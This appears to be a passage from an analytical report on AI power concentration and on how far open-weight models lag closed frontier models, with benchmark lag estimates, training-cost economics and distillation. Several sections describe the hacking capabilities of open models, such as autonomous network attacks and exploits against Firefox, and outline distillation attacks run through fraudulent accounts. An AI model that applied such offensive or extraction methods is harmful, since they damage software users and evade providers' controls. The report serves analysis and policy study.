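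The case that developers can easily catch up has become stronger since then. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. By November 2026, a Kimi model with public weights ranked second on an independent index. This is evidence against a monopoly on released models, but not against a monopoly on models that a few people use in private.

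### Two effects of cheaper training

Cheaper training might seem certain to reduce the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it may not. They start with the money a developer invests in compute, *i*. The price of hardware determines how many calculations that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many calculations. Performance is therefore

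*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ turns money into calculations and *f*ₐ turns calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

The improvement can be very fast. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The two trends that the paper reports account for nearly all of the drop. The number of calculations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years, or by a factor of 4 over four years. Every nine months, better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed, which reduced it by a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together, these trends would cut $1,000 to roughly $6.

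Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too. In the paper's example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all want a new capability that none of them can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has a better one.

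The less a developer spends relative to the leader, the longer it takes to match the leader's current model. Davidson and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers differ only in spending and chip prices stay constant, the wait in years is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's, divided by the logarithm of 3. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait about two years, one with a hundredth about four, and a hobbyist with a hundred-thousandth more than ten. If the leader's spending also grows 2.5 times a year while a follower's stays flat, the follower's wait gets about ten months longer every year.

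All of this assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, which is not true when developers publish their weights. The hobbyist then doesn't have to wait ten years for training to become affordable, only until a well-funded developer catches up with the leader and publishes a model. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that open weights matter, since they can give a newspaper or an opposition party a model it could never have afforded to train. But open weights don't remove the performance effect, so the leader still gets each new capability first and may have a monopoly on it for a while.

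Whether that head start matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader adds very little, and others can catch up. Checking a government's published accounts for errors may have such a ceiling. Other tasks are contests, such as stock trading or a lawsuit, where having a slightly better model can bring most of the rewards. Many struggles over political power are also contests, since each side is trying to outwit the other.

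An executive with large data centres can run many more copies of an open model than its critics can, and run them faster. The paper mentions this as an advantage for defenders, who could use extra compute to stop attacks even when the attackers' models are just as good. Extra compute would be equally useful to a government that wanted to search everyone's messages.

### How much a short lag can hide

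The capability gap between open models and the leader is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the pace of AI progress, so the lag alone is a poor measure of the gap. If open models are four months behind and progress continues at its present pace, an opponent could probably manage with them for many purposes.

AI progress may speed up. Davidson and colleagues report a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. At that pace, nine times the usual one, the same four-month lag would leave open models 36 months' worth of progress behind. Davidson and colleagues compare three years of progress to the difference between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. To keep the gap to four months' worth of progress at recent rates, open developers would have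 to follow within about two weeks.

The 40% is a judgement about something that has never happened. It applies only if AI fully automates AI research, and it leaves a 60% chance that progress in those four months would be slower. In the discussion under a post about this kind of forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author calls the estimates of how far software could improve "especially speculative" and accepts that the true range is much wider than the model assumed. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic acceleration.

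The lag could also change. Open developers might keep pace if they automated their own research soon after the leader did, and if the leader's rapid progress ended, they would catch up a few months later. But they might fall further behind if they lacked the chips to run thousands of AI researchers, or if the leader stopped releasing new models, leaving them nothing to distil. The multiplication is therefore best treated as a reason not to assume that a short lag is safe.

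An executive would still have to turn a temporary lead into lasting power. Truman led the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and could not dictate to Stalin. Removing checks at home might take less time, especially for a leader who already commands the army and the police. Some of those changes would be hard to reverse even after rivals had caught up. A leader with the best AI for four months could use it to win a contested election or to place loyal AI systems throughout the government. An equally good open model published after that might come too late to help.

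The kind of acceleration also matters. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect rapid progress in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. If progress also depended on AI improving chip design and production, power would be spread over many countries and industries, because no single organisation controls the whole supply chain.

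In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley doubts that anyone could keep a breakthrough secret for long, because AI researchers like to publish, companies hire each other's staff partly for their ideas, and California law makes it hard to stop employees from changing jobs. These are good reasons to expect leaks while people do the research. They become weaker if AI does it, since a company's models will not leave for a competitor and the few remaining employees will know less. A breakthrough also may not need to stay secret for long, since six months could be enough if they bring several years of progress.

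### How misuse could strengthen the executive

The spread of AI may not be enough to limit an executive. It could even give the executive more power, if the harm that people do with AI leads the public to demand protection.

Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world into barbarism, or might have ended the centralised police state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers almost the same case and expects a harsher police state. In his thought experiment, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the method. Law and order may then collapse. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments instead confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone's communications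 after a few cities have burned.

Bostrom's general argument starts from the fact that no state can watch its people closely enough to stop every crime in advance. A very small number of people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment do not deter them. Bostrom thinks they could plausibly be more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If a technology allowed each of them to destroy a city, a state could protect itself only by catching them while they prepared, which would require monitoring everyone.

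Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output in total. He expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

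He does not claim that such a technology will arrive or give an overall verdict on whether states should prepare for it. He also warns that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that even a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

Bostrom writes about technology in general, but his argument extends easily to open-weight models. If many people have a dangerous model, some will use it to attack others, and frightened voters may let the executive search homes, read messages and detain suspects. The executive could use the same powers against journalists and opposition parties. It could therefore gain more control over the population even though it no longer has any chance of being the only one with the model.

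The government's response would have to be more or less intrusive depending on the hardware that dangerous models need. If they need a data centre, a government can inspect data centres and leave homes alone. Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies when the ingredients of a dangerous technology are everywhere, as glass and batteries are, and this would be true of AI if dangerous models ran on ordinary laptops. The access effect makes this more likely over time, because a capability that needs a large investment today will need a much smaller one in a few years.

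The blogger Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that criminals with open models will cause billions of dollars in damage by hacking, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thinks the public hates paying to prevent disasters and then overreacts when one happens, as with the September 11 attacks and Covid. Terrorism would have a similar effect, he argues, because AI will probably make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so a small early attack should prompt a ban before a catastrophic one is possible. He admits that AI may improve too fast for the ban to come in time.

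Alexander does not campaign for a ban on open weights. He believes they could save people from becoming "corporate serfs" of the AI companies. He also believes supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that good users can defend themselves against bad ones, although he would be shocked if they succeeded.

A ban of this kind could undo much of the mutual check. American newspapers, law firms and political parties would have to choose between breaking the law and working with ageing models, even if old copies still circulated and new models appeared abroad. The executive's own agencies would probably keep access to the best models. Those best placed to challenge the government openly would lose the most, while criminals would presumably ignore the ban.

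*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether the danger is as great as Bostrom suggests, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's paper partly answers this by estimating that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies a single person would be enough. The objection does not weaken Alexander's prediction, which requires only ordinary criminals who want money.

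Others reply that there are defences besides surveillance. In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the author concedes having overstated Bostrom's position but still rejects the narrower claim that a sufficiently deadly engineered disease would make mass surveillance necessary. Very good vaccines or protective equipment might work instead. Against hacking, defenders can find and repair software flaws before attackers use them, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the most advanced models could help. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped to design.

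These replies are fairly strong against the claim that governments would need such powers. They are weaker as predictions of what governments would do, because a frightened public may accept surveillance even when vaccines or software repairs would protect it better. Much probably depends on whether defences are in place before the first serious attack, and therefore on how much time defenders have to prepare.

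The lag between closed and open models gives them that time. Alexander puts it at about six months and finds it reassuring, because the companies with the best models could use those months to warn people and prepare. But an executive with sole access to the same models could use those months to attack its opponents. A shorter lag would leave the executive less time to do so, but it would also leave hospitals and power companies less time to repair their systems before criminals got the same tools.

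## Measurements of how far open models trail the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best model anyone could rent. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and some differ by six months for the same model.

### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to choose a level of capability and measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it.

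The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 reached 150 on August 7, 2025. The first open-weight model to reach 150 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. The lag at that level was 256 days, or a little over eight months.

The lag can also be measured by looking back from the open model's release. Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025. The closed frontier had therefore been ahead of Kimi K2.6's level for only five months when the model was released, although people who relied on open models had waited eight months for something as good as GPT-5. Both figures are correct. Most published estimates use the backward-looking method, which tends to give the smaller number.

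Raschka measured how far the major open releases since 2024 trailed the frontier, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

These figures measure the lag on the day each open model launched. By December 3, no better open model had come out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A developer may also launch a model on its own service before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls. For anyone who needs a copy that nobody can withdraw,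 the lag lasts until the weights are published.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. No single benchmark works for long, because new models eventually solve nearly all of its tasks, and a benchmark hard enough to compare new models is too hard for older ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, links benchmarks together using a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can then be placed on one scale, as long as other models were run on both benchmarks. The resulting index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

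The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a closely related method. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, and treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI rescales the results so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

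Using its index, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch estimated an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

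The four-month figure is better read as a low estimate than a middle one, because it depends on a lenient test. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the frontier in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average would have been six months.

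Mozilla reached a similar result by a different method. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so with this lag closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about seven hours. Open models had been improving faster by this measure, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

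### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. Estimates of how far behind it was range from about two months to eight. The short ones come from DeepSeek's own report and from the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, who used the main Artificial Analysis index. The longest come from CAISI and from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

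| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

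Much of this spread probably comes from public tests, whose questions and often answers are online and can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%. CAISI also wrote an unpublished test, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

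Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but scored only 42% on PortBench. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and that its overall capability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

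Researchers who compared scores on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that this holds quite widely. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. These figures differ from Epoch's partly because the researchers measured the time from when a closed model passed a certain score to when an open model did, as in the GPT-5 example above. This method gives longer lags than looking back.

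The private results may also exaggerate the gap somewhat. Testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a poor setup there can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results, and it still found a lag of eight months.

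Estimates conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Yaroslavvb found that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had more recently been about 2 to 3.5 months.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and extended it until it reached zero on December 3. Dborin did not take this projection very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

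Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to measure every past model with one fixed set. This is a likely reason for the confusion. Yaroslavvb's index uses a fixed set, applying the hard tests of 2026 to models from 2023 and 2024, which score so low that their order is partly noise. The peak in December 2024 may therefore be less reliable than the recent figures. None of these studies gives a strong reason to expect the lag to disappear soon or become much longer.

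### Hacking ability and the official assessments

An overall index averages skills that differ greatly in how much they matter in a struggle for power. Writing web pages well is unlikely to help an opposition movement resist a government, but finding flaws in software might. The same model can be ahead of the frontier on one skill and far behind it on another.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, when it came out in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, meaning the parts of a website that users see. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published a week after the release, found the model well below the frontier at hacking.

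Kimi K3 trailed the best models on two tests of hacking ability. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking over the target. The best closed models reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

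But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could break into small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than a real attack on a careful organisation.

AISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5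 had made in April 2026.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, within months. Z.ai says it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models find real security flaws. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). On September 17, CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

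Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and officials see open ones as dangerous, but an independent estimate of the lag is similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3's score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

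Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag in a very different skill. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. A weakness specific to hacking therefore probably does not explain why these lags are longer than Epoch's general average.

### What unreleased models do to the estimates

These lags all start from the date a closed developer released or announced a model, but its staff may have had the model for months by then. If the developer finishes a model three months before release, and an open model catches up four months after release, the developer's staff have been ahead of open models for seven months.

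Counting from a frontier model's release can understate how far open models trail it. OpenAI demonstrated o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score of 147.3 on Epoch's index on January 27, 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release and more than thirteen months after the demonstration. The longer figure assumes that the demonstrated version was as capable as the released one. OpenAI's staff had presumably begun using the model some time before the demonstration.

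Developers sometimes let outsiders test models that are not generally available. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included one such model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model tested, and 57% for Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview therefore widens the gap in hacking from 20 to 36 percentage points. It makes little difference on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

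Epoch's index covers only models with enough public results, and Epoch says this is one reason its estimate may be too low. When Todd wrote about the index, Epoch had no official score for Mythos Preview. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Nobody outside the companies can say how much earlier, and the delay could vary between models.

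Developers of open models also have private versions. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, planning to publish the weights on July 27. The published lag applies to outsiders who rely on downloaded copies. A Chinese executive that could get models directly from Chinese developers would trail American companies by less.

### From months to power

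The measurements put a rough limit on how long exclusive possession can last. If open developers keep publishing at their recent pace, an executive that controlled the best closed models could expect sole access to a newly released capability for roughly three to ten months, plus however long it had the model before release. That is much shorter than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb but longer than most election campaigns.

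The value of such a lead also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on most of the measures it examined sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared, although progress on a test of unusual programming tasks did not. But the average gap on Epoch's index grew only from about 7 points to 8 between its two studies. Because the points are not equal units of usefulness, this doesn't prove that the practical advantage has stayed about the same, but it suggests that faster progress had not yet left open models far behind by May 2026.

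A model can also be several months behind and still be dangerous or useful. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser through flaws that Firefox's developers had fixed in public code but not yet in the version users had. The model built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model could have done this half a year earlier, but that lag does not reduce the risk to someone with an unpatched browser.

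A lower price can also partly make up for a lag. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A DeepSeek user could therefore make dozens of attempts for the price of one with Claude. This helps most when it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked, as with a program that either runs or crashes. Extra attempts are less useful for a legal argument or a political strategy, which may get only one chance.

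The lag is longer for people running a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. An organisation that can rent or buy many chips may be three months behind, while a dissident who does not trust any data centre might be nearly a year behind.

How far open models trail the frontier also depends on where the next ones come from. On December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model. It scored 323 on his chosen index, against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader. Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days before December 3, so the best American open model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

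If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing model weights, users outside China would have to wait for Amazon or another developer to surpass Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag would then probably grow from three months towards six. That would be a real loss, but it would not restore a monopoly unless the US government also stopped Amazon from publishing.

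## How developers replicate frontier models, and what it costs

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading closed models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. That figure is probably accurate, but it excludes the other costs of developing the model, so it doesn't support the conclusion many people drew from it, that almost anyone could copy a frontier model.

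Whether a government could lengthen the current lag depends on how followers catch up, especially how much they learn from the closed models.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Its 671 billion parameters sit mostly in many small sub-networks, and for each token (a word or part of a word) the model uses only a few of them, with 37 billion parameters in all. This saves a great deal of compute, because training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

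*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. With 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training cost at $5.576 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. To work around the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers had the chips exchange data while they were still calculating. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

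These numbers, which some people doubted, fit other evidence about training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from standard formulas that such a run should take about 2.5 million chip-hours. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips. Llama also used eleven times as many parameters for each token, all 405 billion of them, and trained on a similar amount of text. Most of V3's saving therefore probably came from its mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had published in 2017.

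American models had cost far more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites estimates of $79 million in compute for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and Davidson and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $11 million by the time V3 came out, and V3 cost about half that.

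DeepSeek says its $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $60 million at a rough price of $30,000 each. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the total excludes the cost of training that model. A newcomer with $5.6 million and no experienced team could not have made V3.

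In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, as *LLMs4All* (2025) notes. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek set the model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer received a score of

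*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answers then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

In an early experiment that used only this method, the model's success rate on problems from a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model had no solutions from a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, again excluding the cost of earlier research.

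### How the 2026 models differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pre-training took about three times as many calculations as V3's, and would have cost roughly $16 million at V3's efficiency and the same GPU rental price. V4 Pro also uses a new form of attention, the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones, which reduces the computation and memory needed for long documents. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the calculations per token that V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text.

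Moonshot has grown its models faster. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. A year later Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion, of which *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts 104 billion as active. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that better design and training let the company use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as it had with K2. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the work to speed up the low-level programs that run on the chips.

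A developer can improve a model without a new pre-training run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has 743 billion parameters, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai had an AI "judge agent" check that practice problems were solvable before giving them to the model. Z.ai also automated some of the rewards. Good practice problems and worked answers have therefore become very valuable, and a closed model can supply both.

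### How methods, staff and weights travel

Many of the methods developers need to catch up with frontier models have been published. In 2024 researchers published Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training that helps it learn more from each token. Moonshot adapted it for Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses an attention method that DeepSeek had published, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The leading American companies now publish fewer of their methods, but Chinese developers publish enough to learn from each other. A ban on the sale of American models would not interrupt this exchange.

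People also carry knowledge. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research at Google. Experience abroad seems to matter less than it once did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions.

Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete shortcut. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. Such files help developers build data centres but do not give them a model. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of copying Claude's capabilities through distillation, not of stealing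 its weights.

### How distillation works

1. A developer writes or collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or asking another model to grade it.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the teacher's text one token at a time.
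5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, so that the student can improve on what it copied.

In the fourth step, training reduces the quantity

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. The quantity is large when the teacher's words surprise the student, and it falls as the student learns to expect them.

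Developers routinely distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single student model. The student wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities the specialists assigned to each token. This gives the student much more information per token than copying finished text does, but it requires access to the teacher model's probabilities, which outsiders can't get from Claude.

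In its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested how much a small model gains from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, solved 73% of a set of competition problems. The same Qwen model solved 47% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

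### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made similar accusations against seven Chinese companies, with much larger numbers.

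| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None reported | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 in 20 days |

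The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' output, and kept exchanges for training.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report were far fewer than the 800,000 examples it had used on its small models, while the 12.1 million in September were about fifteen times that 800,000. But some of the later exchanges mainly served customers, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic traced the accounts largely through records that outsiders cannot check. It also has an interest in the result because it competes with these companies and campaigns for export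 controls on chips.

Two House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accepted the charge in November 2026, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees cite federal investigations but also consulted the American developers, so their finding only partly corroborates those companies' claims.

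DeepSeek gave its fullest reply when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train V3 included text written by such models, but said it had not added that text on purpose. This reply answers the accusation about R1 but not the later ones about Claude.

Another defence is that everyone distils. When Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations, it asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Its moral complaint is weakened by its own downloading of books from pirate libraries, which led to a lawsuit by authors that it agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. These arguments have little to do with whether the Chinese models depend on American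 ones.

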